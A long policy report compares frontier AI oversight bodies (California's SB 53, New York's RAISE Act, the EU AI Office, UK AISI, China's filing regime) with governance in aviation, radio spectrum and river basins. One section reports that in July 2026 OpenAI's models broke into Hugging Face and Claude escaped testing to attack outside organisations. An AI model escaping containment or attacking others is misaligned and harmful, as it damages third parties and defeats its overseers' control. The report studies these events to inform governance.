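State law imposes binding duties that federal policy does not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law requires advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and protects whistleblowers.

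Large developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes that the state may share them with the federal government. Developers must also confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

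California's attorney general enforces SB 53 with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The EU's maximum fine for a company of Alphabet's size is thousands of times larger. SB 53 gives the state no power to license a model before release. The law works mostly by requiring developers to write down their plans and holding them to those plans.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and places a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer operating in both states will have to report the same incident to two agencies, each with its own deadline.

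Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, could remove this duplication. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter. A law that cancelled state rules without replacing them has therefore probably become harder to pass.

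### Britain and China

AISI tests models with developers' cooperation and has no power to license or fine the developers. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the institute's set-up freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

The institute also has close ties to the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. A task-specific body with many member states could hardly have such access to one country's leader, or the influence that comes with it.

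China, by contrast, controls entry to its market. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of shaping public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Filing works much like a licence because companies must do it before a public launch. The assessments focus heavily on what a service may tell its users, including about politics. The rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering a service to the public in China, so they do little to address dangers that arise during training or internal use.

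### Bodies with members of their own

Governments have also set up a growing number of international AI bodies. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) lists several from 2024 and 2025 alone and warns of duplication and contradictory rules. Sabbah and Uziel work for Israel's National Digital Agency but wrote in a personal capacity. They sort the bodies by whether each deals with infrastructure such as chips, the models themselves, or how people use them. Companies such as Google and Microsoft work in all three areas, so no single organisation sees everything they do.

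The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to Hooghe and Marks's task-specific type. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, so it cuts across other alliances. It deals only with how to test and document advanced models. However, it lacks authority, since members can ignore its shared methods and developers have no obligations to it.

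The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that the EU ratified in May 2026. The treaty binds the states that join it, and they must then act through their own laws. Sabbah and Uziel describe its focus as AI in the public sector, so it affects the companies that train frontier models only indirectly.

In 2025, the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but cannot set rules. It resembles a specialised agency inside a general-purpose organisation, since its task is narrow but it has no member states of its own. Sabbah and Uziel oppose giving the UN a larger role because they consider it slow and fear that non-democratic states would have too much influence. The second concern reflects the trade-off over size that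 Hooghe and colleagues describe.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to share safety research and information. Clayton may also allow companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Neither would count as a task-specific body while its rules remained voluntary.

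Some governments want stronger international arrangements. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU is pressing for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In Zürn's terms, the EU is seeking agreement where the political centre is weak.

### An inventory

| Body | Legal basis | Whom it covers or includes | Can it compel a developer? | Type |
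|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Companies placing general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes: documents, access, withdrawal, fines through the Commission | Specialised agency |
| National authorities in the EU | AI Act and national law | Most other AI systems in their country | Yes, for systems | Specialised agencies |
| US FTC | Federal statute | Companies doing business in the US | Yes, under consumer and competition law | Specialised agency |
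| CAISI | Part of the Commerce Department | Developers that agree to a review | No | Specialised agency |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | Senior federal officials | No | Committee of a territorial government |
| White House Accord | Signed pledge | Six companies | No | Voluntary agreement |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Yes: reports and penalties | Offices of a territorial government |
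| New York's oversight office | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yes: reports and penalties | Office of a territorial government |
| UK AISI | Part of a ministry | Developers that cooperate | No | Specialised agency |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | National regulations | Public AI services in China | Yes: filing before launch | Specialised agency |
| International network of institutes | Agreement among governments | Governments with testing programmes | No | Task-specific, without authority |
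| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | States that join | No, it binds states | Single-subject treaty of a broader organisation |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | 40 experts | No | Advisory part of a general-purpose organisation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry agreement | Member companies | No | Private association |

### One set of incidents, several authorities

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked outside organisations. Several authorities then took an interest in the same events:

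- The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.
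- The FTC opened its own investigation.
- The Super Intelligence Force told all developers to report such behaviour.
- California would be owed a report of any incident that met its statutory definition of a critical safety incident.

A company thus has to report the same failure to officials with different questions, deadlines and powers. Berry's work on special districts would predict this burden, although most of the overlapping authorities here belong to territorial governments. The overlap also has a benefit, because the Commission can fine a company for poor risk assessment, whereas the accord covers risk assessment only through promises.

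Using that power against American companies creates political problems for the EU. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A territorial government that regulates through its market has to consider how the developers' home government will respond.

The Act may not apply to the incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubted this because both escapes happened during testing. The EU's rules apply most clearly once a model is on the market, and China's once a service is open to the public. California's confidential summaries cover models in use inside the laboratory, where the escapes began, but SB 53 gives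 the state's Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test.

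## What does aviation safety show?

Because aircraft cross borders, lax inspections in one country can kill passengers from another. Since the 1940s, states have managed this risk through two layers of authority. ICAO, the task-specific layer, writes common standards for civil aviation. Territorial governments put the standards into law, inspect airlines and manufacturers, and decide who may enter their airspace. Several proposals for an international AI body use ICAO as their model, but territorial governments do nearly all the enforcement in aviation.

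### Global standards and national certificates

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, opens by recognising that each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. An airline needs a state's permission to run scheduled flights into or over it. The treaty covers only civil aircraft, not those used by the military, customs or police.

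ICAO's Council, a smaller group of states that all members elect, adopts its standards. A standard needs a two-thirds vote of the Council and then takes effect unless a majority of member states register their disapproval. No single state can therefore block a standard, which makes Scharpf's law less of a problem for ICAO's 193 members. But a government that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, may keep its own practice if it notifies ICAO, which tells the other members. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, states cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air.

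Each aircraft has one nationality, that of the state that registers it. That state issues or validates the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences. Other states must accept these documents, provided the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. This is mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's tests or certificates instead of repeating them. For new designs, the authority in the manufacturer's home country examines the design in detail, and other authorities accept much of that work under bilateral agreements.

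Mutual recognition avoids much duplicate inspection, but it makes each state rely on officials it does not control. States therefore need a way to find out how good those officials are.

### Audits and market access

ICAO began auditing its member states in 1999. Its auditors examine governments rather than airlines, using a standard list of questions (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024) about matters such as a state's aviation law, the training of its inspectors and its handling of known faults. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it is satisfactory. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average of 68.67 per cent across 159 states at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent in 2014. States scored lowest, at 57.14 per cent, on resolving safety problems they had found. Between successive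 audits, 50 scores rose by an average of about 21 points and 39 fell by an average of about 15.

By mid-2008 every member state had agreed to let ICAO publish their results, according to AeroSafety World (2008), though the public version could be a one-page chart. ICAO can do little about a bad score beyond publishing it. The sanctions in the Chicago Convention apply only after a formal dispute between states. Members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and the Assembly, in which every state has a vote, must suspend the voting rights of a state in default.

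Governments with large aviation markets penalize poor oversight abroad by restricting access to those markets. Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, American officials use ICAO's standards to judge how well a foreign authority supervises its airlines. Airlines from a Category 1 country may apply to fly to the United States, or to carry passengers under an American airline's flight numbers. Airlines from a Category 2 country, which does not meet the standards, may keep their existing US services under closer surveillance but may not add any, according to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2000). The FAA moved Malaysia from Category 1 to Category 2 after reassessing it in 2019.

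In 2022, the FAA added an earlier step (Federal Register, 2022). As soon as it tells a foreign authority that safety concerns call for a reassessment, it freezes that country's US services at their current level and stops accepting the authority's certificates under bilateral agreements.

The EU publishes a list of airlines that may not fly to, from or over its territory. Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026) counts 154 banned airlines. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose authorities supervise them inadequately, according to the press release in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Delpero's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?* (2026) explains that the EU can also list airlines that do not serve Europe, as a warning. A survey in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) found that 8 per cent of Europeans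 would still book with a listed airline, though only 12 per cent check the list before flying.

Kyrgyzstan's experience suggests that such a ban can change a government's conduct, but slowly. The EU barred all Kyrgyz airlines when the list began in 2006. The country's aviation authority recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to get off the list, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The EU lifted the ban in June 2026.

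The American ratings and the European list both refer to standards set by ICAO, so a government that closes its market can point to a common rule instead of one it wrote itself. That makes the penalty harder to dismiss as protectionism.

### Do audits reduce accidents?

Audit scores and accidents are linked, but the evidence does not establish that audits prevent accidents. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) compared states' compliance with ICAO standards and their fatality rates in commercial aviation. Using a negative binomial regression, which suits counts of rare, unevenly spread events, they found that the two were related, but that fatality rates also varied with GDP and population. A rich state can afford competent inspectors and newer aircraft, so compliance may partly reflect wealth.

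An ICAO report quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* also found that audit scores correlated with accident rates. By the end of 2010 ICAO had audited 93 per cent of its members, whose operators accounted for 99 per cent of world air traffic, so the correlation is unlikely to come from an unusual group of states. But it too may reflect differences in wealth.

ICAO has also compared the number of fatal accidents with a projection of how many there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had applied to the growing traffic of later years. Actual fatal accidents declined over the period. But technology also improved in those years, and ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors".

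The FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed, and by 2022 it had placed 90 per cent of rated countries in Category 1. The Federal Register notice presents this as broad evidence that the ratings work. But the FAA removes countries from its list when their airlines have no US services and their authorities have little contact with the FAA, so some of the improvement may come from weak authorities dropping off the list. The figures also measure the quality of supervision, not the number of crashes.

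### From the Joint Aviation Authorities to an EU agency

Europe tried a task-specific body for certification before it gave the job to a territorial government. In 1970, several national aviation authorities began writing common technical codes for large aircraft, and their cooperation grew into the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). The JAA was an association of regulators, including some from outside the European Community, and had no legal power over its members.

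Teams from several countries examined a new aircraft together, so the manufacturer did not have to undergo a full examination in each country. But the JAA could only recommend a certificate, and each national authority then issued its own and could add conditions. The common codes also had no legal force until governments wrote them into law, which they did at different speeds and with national variations.

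The JAA's technical work earned respect abroad. In a 2000 Federal Register notice, the FAA listed the JAA and ICAO as sources it might rely on when judging foreign authorities. But the JAA could not issue a single certificate valid everywhere or make a reluctant member apply a code. The European Community made some of the codes binding in 1991. In 2002 it passed a law creating the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which opened in 2003 and took over the certification of aircraft designs. The JAA closed in 2009.

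EASA is a specialised agency of the EU, a territorial government, and its creation gave certification legal force. Its design certificates are valid throughout the EU, while national authorities still certify individual aircraft and most airlines under EU rules. Countries outside the EU lost their equal standing. Norway and Switzerland take part by agreement, but they have to apply EU law and have no vote on the agency's board.

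The JAA's members could make this change because most of the important ones already belonged to the European Community, which could pass binding laws. The members of the international network of AI testing institutes have no common legislature, so they could not hand the work to one, as the Europeans did, if the network's voluntary methods proved too weak.

### Nine blocks of airspace

The EU had less success in reorganising air traffic control. Each national provider managed its own country's airspace, in sectors that followed political borders rather than flight paths. In 2001 the Commission proposed control areas that would cross borders and be large enough to run efficiently. Under EU laws of 2004 and 2009, states set up nine "functional airspace blocks", each covering one or more neighbouring countries. On paper, these blocks were organised around a task, much like Hooghe and Marks's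 task-specific jurisdictions.

The European Court of Auditors' *Single European Sky* (2017) found that none of the nine blocks had achieved cross-border control services, merged control centres or a common charging zone. The blocks had become forums where neighbouring regulators and providers cooperated, mostly on technical and regulatory matters. Much of that cooperation had begun before the blocks existed, and some of it crossed block boundaries. None of the five countries the auditors visited could estimate precisely what its block cost, and nobody they visited could demonstrate a tangible benefit to airlines.

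The 2009 version of the legislation was weaker, letting states satisfy the requirement through "enhanced cooperation" instead of integrated management. Governments wanted to protect their sovereignty and their national providers' revenue and jobs. The Commission disagreed with them about what the law required but never pursued a case at the European Court of Justice.

The auditors drew on a comparison with the United States, where a single organisation controls the whole airspace.

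| 2014 | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Area (million km²) | 12 | 15 |
| Flights under air traffic control (million) | 10 | 15 |
| Organisations controlling flights between airports | 37 | 1 |
| Control centres for those flights | 63 | 23 |
| Total staff | 56,300 | 31,500 |
| Flight hours handled per controller | 834 | 1,767 |

Traffic patterns and politics differ between the two, so fragmentation does not explain the whole gap. But the auditors also found that larger European centres tended to be more productive. They cited a 2004 estimate that fragmentation cost between €880 million and €1.4 billion a year.

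States can share a control centre. Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation with 41 members, runs one at Maastricht that handles the upper airspace of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Those governments gave the job to a common body, whereas the functional airspace blocks left all the national providers in place and asked them to cooperate. An AI body whose members all kept their own testing offices, budgets and staff could likewise add meetings without reducing duplicate testing.

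### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual recognition faced a severe test in 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. On 29 October 2018, an aircraft operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not recover.

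The FAA had certified the design, and authorities elsewhere had largely relied on its work. The FAA had itself relied on Boeing. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf, so it doesn't need its own engineer for every component. Later inquiries found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about how the software worked.

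After the second crash, the FAA at first maintained that the aircraft was airworthy. China grounded the type on 11 March, followed by EASA, the United Kingdom and others on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. ICAO could not have ordered a grounding, and no authority needed its permission to impose one. Each state used the control over its own airspace that the Chicago Convention had preserved.

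Other authorities then became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. The FAA cleared a modified version of the aircraft in November 2020. EASA insisted on its own review and test flights before clearing it in January 2021, with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023.

Mutual recognition had spread one authority's mistake to fleets around the world, so in this respect certification quality was a weakest-link good. Other states used their reserved powers to limit the damage within days. A world authority with the sole right to certify aircraft would have avoided more duplicate work, but nobody outside it could have overruled it.

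Supervising delegated checks is also a problem outside the United States. According to ICAO, some countries, though fewer than half, have no effective process for it. Frontier AI oversight depends even more on the developers' own work, under both the White House accord and California's SB 53. An authority that accepted another country's evaluation of a model would need to know which tests the developer had run itself.

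### The conditions for cooperation

Crashes are hard to hide. The Chicago Convention requires the country where a serious accident happens to open an inquiry, admit observers from the state where the aircraft is registered, and send that state the findings. Practice falls short, since ICAO reports that only 44 per cent of states have an independent investigation authority.

Frontier AI partly shares this condition. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that draws on news reports, so they reflect press attention as well as harm. A failure inside a laboratory may not be visible from outside, and much of what the public knows about the escapes of July 2026 comes from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

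States also share an interest in air safety. A state that wants its airlines to land abroad has to admit foreign aircraft and care about their condition. A crash can frighten passengers away from airlines that had nothing to do with it. Accidents that cross borders give governments a similar reason to cooperate on AI, but governments also regard the most capable models as a commercial and military advantage. The Chicago Convention avoided that conflict by leaving out military aircraft. An AI agreement could not exclude military systems so easily, because a hospital and an army can use the same model.

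Air safety is fairly separable from other subjects, though regulators sometimes clash, as American aviation and telecoms regulators did over 5G signals near airports. Aviation also changes slowly. A new airliner takes years to certify and may fly for decades, which gives ICAO time to write a standard and its auditors time to return. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a certificate could be out of date before a second country recognised it.

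Aircraft are easy to identify. Each has one registration, carries its certificates on board and has to land at an airport that some government controls. The few companies that train frontier models are just as easy to identify, and the EU can order them to withdraw a model from its market. Copies of a model are harder to trace because no registry assigns them a nationality.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring models in use, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules on them. Fifteen could already use commercial technology, but only where the company running the model cooperated and its users had limited skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state. Closing a market to a company, as the FAA and the EU do to unsafe airlines, can therefore restrain one that wants foreign customers, but it does little to restrain a government or a thief running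 a private copy of a model.

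## What does the radio spectrum show?

Governments cannot stop radio signals at the border the way they can bar unsafe airlines from landing. Shortwave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and travel between continents, FM signals cross narrow seas such as the Adriatic, and one satellite can reach dozens of countries. Use of a frequency is also rival, meaning that one user leaves less for others. When two transmitters in the same area use the same frequency, a receiver may be unable to separate their signals. Engineers call this harmful interference if it endangers a safety service or seriously disrupts any other radio service.

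States have shared out radio frequencies by treaty since 1906. The treaty is now called the Radio Regulations, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva with 194 member states, administers it. Like ICAO, the ITU is a task-specific body with nearly worldwide membership. It does not license transmitters itself and cannot fine anyone.

### From the treaty to a licence

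1. **Allocation.** The Radio Regulations divide the spectrum into bands and allocate each band to one or more services, such as broadcasting or air navigation. A service may be primary or secondary in its band. As Restrepo explains in *ITU Radio Regulations*, a secondary station must not disturb a primary one and cannot claim protection from it, even if the primary station arrives later.
2. **Revision.** Member states revise the treaty at a World Radiocommunication Conference every three or four years. The results bind all of them, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator. European regulators agree on common positions beforehand, which reduces the number of parties bargaining at the conference.
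3. **Coordination.** A state that plans a satellite network, or another station likely to affect its neighbours, sends the technical details to the ITU. The ITU publishes them, and the affected states can object and negotiate.
4. **Recording.** The ITU enters the agreed use in its Master International Frequency Register. An entry that conforms to the rules has a right to international recognition, so other states must take it into account when they assign frequencies.
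5. **Licensing.** Each government licenses the transmitters on its own territory. In the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does this, often by auction.
6. **Disputes.** States first try to settle interference between themselves. If they fail, they can go to the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of 12 elected experts.

Users have a reason to follow the rules because registration protects their signals. Small disputes can therefore end without a penalty. After Britain complained of interference with BBC shortwave broadcasts, China monitored the frequency and reported hearing only the BBC. British monitors have found no interference since 26 March 2026. The Board could close the matter by thanking both governments, regardless of who had caused the interference.

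Changing the rules takes longer. Satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones operate under an experimental ITU rule. In *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules*, de Looper (2026) reports that Spanish, British and American regulators want the next conference, in Shanghai in October 2027, to write a permanent one. Kane and Scherer, of a Washington think tank, warn in *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (2026) that China will push for rules that harm American interests. The United States and China still revise the same treaty, as Hooghe and colleagues would expect of a body with a narrow subject.

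### Twenty years of Italian interference

Italian FM stations have disrupted broadcasts in neighbouring countries for about two decades. A 1984 regional agreement lists the FM frequencies that each country may use, but Italy has allowed stations that its neighbours never agreed to. Croatia has sent about 11,700 interference reports, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). In March 2026, Croatia, France, Malta, Slovenia and Switzerland told the Board that nothing had improved.

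Italy offered to compensate broadcasters that gave up their licences, partly because its laws and courts made it difficult to force them, but it has since abandoned the scheme. In November 2025 the European Commission sent Italy a formal notice, as RedTech reported. This is the first step in a procedure that can lead to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose heavy fines. Italy then gave the Commission a detailed action plan, and one Board member regretted that it had done so only under this pressure.

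Despite the plan, Italy's neighbours had found new cases of interference by July 2026, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). Italy had also suspended its FM talks with France, citing the Commission's procedure. The Board replied that the procedure did not release Italy from its ITU obligations.

Italy did more within a few months of the EU threatening fines than it had in years of ITU appeals. The Commission could make that threat only because Italy belongs to the EU. Switzerland is not a member, so it can complain to the Board but has no right to the Commission's help.

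Interference here harms one side more than the other. An Italian station can drown out a Croatian one across the Adriatic and still keep its audience at home, so it has little reason of its own to stop.

### Satellites that exist only on paper

Satellite operators need frequencies before they launch, so governments file plans for them years in advance. Earlier filings get priority, which tempts operators to claim frequencies for satellites they may never build. The ITU reduced an earlier wave of these "paper satellites" by charging for processing each filing.

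Fees deter rich companies much less. Operators of large constellations in low orbit could also launch one satellite and keep the rights for thousands more, as Main Engine Cut Off's *ITU Updates Megaconstellations Milestones* (2019) explained. The 2019 conference closed this loophole for the main broadband bands. An operator still has seven years to start using its frequencies, but must then launch 10 per cent of its satellites within two years of the end of that period, 50 per cent within five and all within seven.

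An operator planning a constellation of 1,000 satellites must launch 100 by the ninth year, 500 by the twelfth and 1,000 by the fourteenth. If it has launched only 600 by then, it keeps the rights for 600.

The Board has enforced such limits. In July 2026 it refused to give Australia two more years to launch a satellite because the operator had knowingly chosen an unproven design. It also cancelled the register entry of a Chinese satellite network after China failed to answer requests for evidence that the network was operating. In November, de Selding (2026) reported that the ITU had extended a deadline for the company Open Cosmos but halved its planned constellation.

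Operators can still request more than the milestones will let them keep. At the end of 2025, one government filed plans for 200,000 satellites. In March 2026, ITU staff were taking 14 months to process coordination requests, although the rules allow only four. One Board member warned that such delays could lead governments and operators to disregard the rules. A register of AI models or data centres could face the same problem if early registration brought an advantage.

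### Starlink in Iran and the jamming of satellites

The Board can cancel an unused entry, but it cannot suspend a working one as punishment. Iran has complained since 2023 that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, operates on its territory without permission. Iranians have used the service to get around their government's internet shutdowns, so the dispute concerns censorship as well as radio licensing.

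SpaceX is American, but Norway made the main ITU filings for Starlink and is therefore responsible for them. Norway argued that no rule explicitly required it to make SpaceX switch off the terminals. The Board pointed out that Starlink had recently located and disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally elsewhere. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records the Board's conclusion that Norway had broken the rules and that the Board had no authority to suspend the frequencies. The United States objected that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board could only repeat its requests, publish the case and refer the problem to the 2027 conference.

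Deliberate jamming is even harder to stop. Sweden and Russia set up a direct channel for complaints about interference with the Astra 4A satellite. Russian officials acknowledged Sweden's complaint promptly, but the interference continued as of March 2026. Russia accuses Ukraine of jamming a Russian satellite, and ITU staff doubted that Ukraine would answer while the two countries were at war. Under the ITU's constitution, states also remain free to run military radio installations, but they should avoid interference as far as possible.

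De Selding argues in *On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites* that the Iranian and European disputes suggest the ITU would struggle to take on space debris and satellite collisions as well. Giving AI oversight to an established body would mean relying on the same weak powers, though governments might be tempted by the body's existing staff and membership.

### 5G and aircraft altimeters

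The ITU's rules did not prevent a serious dispute between two US agencies, the FCC and the FAA, over radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Pilots depend on them when landing in poor visibility. The airline associations A4A and IATA (2022) told the FAA that other systems also use the altimeters' readings, including those that warn of nearby terrain or sudden changes in wind.

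Altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz (GHz). In 2020 the FCC decided to move satellite services out of the 3.7 to 3.98 GHz range, part of the "C-band", and offer it for 5G mobile networks. It considered the 220 megahertz gap wide enough to protect altimeters. In a study published that year, an aviation standards group warned that 5G signals could interfere with altimeters, because many of them also pick up signals from outside their own band.

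The auction went ahead and raised $81 billion, including $45.45 billion from Verizon and $23.4 billion from AT&T, according to TechRadar's *Verizon, AT&T forced to delay 5G rollout due to cockpit fears*. The companies already held licences from one federal agency when another moved to restrict flights near their transmitters.

- **November 2021.** The FAA warned airlines and pilots about possible interference. Verizon and AT&T postponed their launch from 5 December to 5 January.
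- **December 2021.** The FAA ordered limits on landings that depend on altimeters wherever 5G signals might interfere. On 31 December the transport secretary and the head of the FAA asked for two more weeks.
- **January 2022.** The companies first refused. Their chief executives pointed out that they would begin with frequencies at least 400 MHz from those of altimeters, as TechRadar's *Verizon and AT&T will delay 5G C-Band rollout* reported. On 3 January they agreed to wait until 19 January, and the White House announced a settlement. They launched on that date but left some transmitters near airports switched off. On 28 January the FAA cleared them to use more.

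As Price (2022) put it, everybody blamed somebody else at a congressional hearing on 3 February. The head of the FAA blamed the wireless companies. Nicholas Calio, head of the airlines' association, blamed the FCC for failing to deal with the safety concerns. Meredith Baker, head of the wireless industry's association, argued that 5G and aviation could safely coexist.

Each agency had a defensible position. The FCC's task is to make good use of spectrum, and it expects receivers to reject signals from outside their band. The FAA's task is to prevent crashes, so it restricts a system until someone shows that it is safe. Dividing the work by subject had left a problem that fell partly under each agency. Neither had to bear the full cost of its decision, since the FCC did not have to replace altimeters and the FAA did not have to compensate companies for idle licences.

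The two agencies belonged to the same territorial government, so the president could press both to settle. They reached a compromise in about two months, but it left the technical disagreement unresolved. Airlines then spent more than a year fitting filters or new altimeters while the wireless companies continued to limit service around airports.

The FCC is handling its next C-band auction differently. In 2027 it will sell frequencies up to 4.14 GHz, only 60 MHz below those the altimeters use. The FCC's chairman said the agency had coordinated the plan closely with the FAA (Forrester, 2026, *FCC confirms C-band auction*). The FCC has also proposed that wireless companies help pay for the altimeter upgrades the FAA requires (Ryan, 2026, *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*). Service will begin in December 2030 at the earliest, which gives airlines time to install the new equipment.

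A general-purpose government can make such trades across policy areas. Congress ordered the sale, one agency can raise money from it, and another can require the upgrades. An international telecoms body and an international aviation body would have to negotiate such a deal with no higher authority over both. The same would apply to separate bodies for compute and evaluations.

### Would AI developers gain by following the rules?

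Two radio stations near a border both lose listeners if they use the same channel. Once each has its own channel, neither gains by moving to the other's. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and agreements in such games are largely self-enforcing.

Testing a model before release works differently from using the radio spectrum. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two developers each earn 10 if both test thoroughly. A developer that skips the tests releases its model sooner, so it gains 5 and its rival loses 5. Each decision to skip also reduces both companies' earnings by 3, because accidents damage the whole industry's reputation.

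| Profit of A, profit of B | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A skips tests** | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever developer B does, A earns more by skipping testing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn 4 instead of 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma behind Scharpf's law. If skipping cost the company that did it 6 instead of 3, each would earn more by testing, whatever its rival did. So the incentive to test depends on how much of the harm falls on the developer that causes it. Fines, legal liability and lost customers all raise that share.

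Like radio users, AI developers do share some interests. A common format for test results would save them from repeating work for several governments. An attack that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's, so each company benefits from warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face affected a platform that many developers use. The Frontier Model Forum serves these shared interests. But much of the potential harm from AI would fall on people who neither build nor buy the models.

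Interference is also easier to detect than a skipped test, which outsiders may never learn about. A broadcaster notices when its signal fails, and engineers can often locate the source of the interference.

The ITU can offer users protection for their signals in return for registration. An AI body could not offer developers anything as directly useful. The nearest equivalent would be easier entry to foreign markets for models that pass its tests, but only territorial governments can grant that.

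## What do river-basin authorities show?

A country that dams a river or lets its factories discharge waste into it keeps the benefit, while much of the harm falls on countries downstream. This harm runs one way, unlike interference between two radio stations on the same channel, which can spoil both signals. Careless AI developers can similarly harm outsiders while keeping the benefit.

River basins are the standard example of drawing a jurisdiction around a problem. A basin is the area that drains into one river, and its edges rarely match political borders, so governments that share a river often set up a joint body to manage it. *The Institutional Design of River Basin Organizations* (Schmeier 2013) lists 119 such bodies on international rivers and lakes.

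Four well-known basin bodies, two of them inside federal countries, differ in who belongs, how they vote and what they can order.

| Body | Members | Voting rule | Powers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River Basin Commission | Four US states and the federal government | Majority, with unanimity on a few matters | Approves projects and sets binding pollution standards | Stopped a large dam and banned fracking in the basin |
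| International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine | Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the EU | Unanimity | Makes recommendations | Much cleaner water, but few salmon |
| Murray-Darling Basin Authority | None; the Australian government appoints its board | Board decisions, with the plan adopted by a federal minister | Prepares binding limits on water use | Water returned to the rivers, but weak compliance in places |
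| Mekong River Commission | Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam | Unanimity | Runs consultations on projects | Shared data, but no settlement on dams |

### Majority rule on the Delaware

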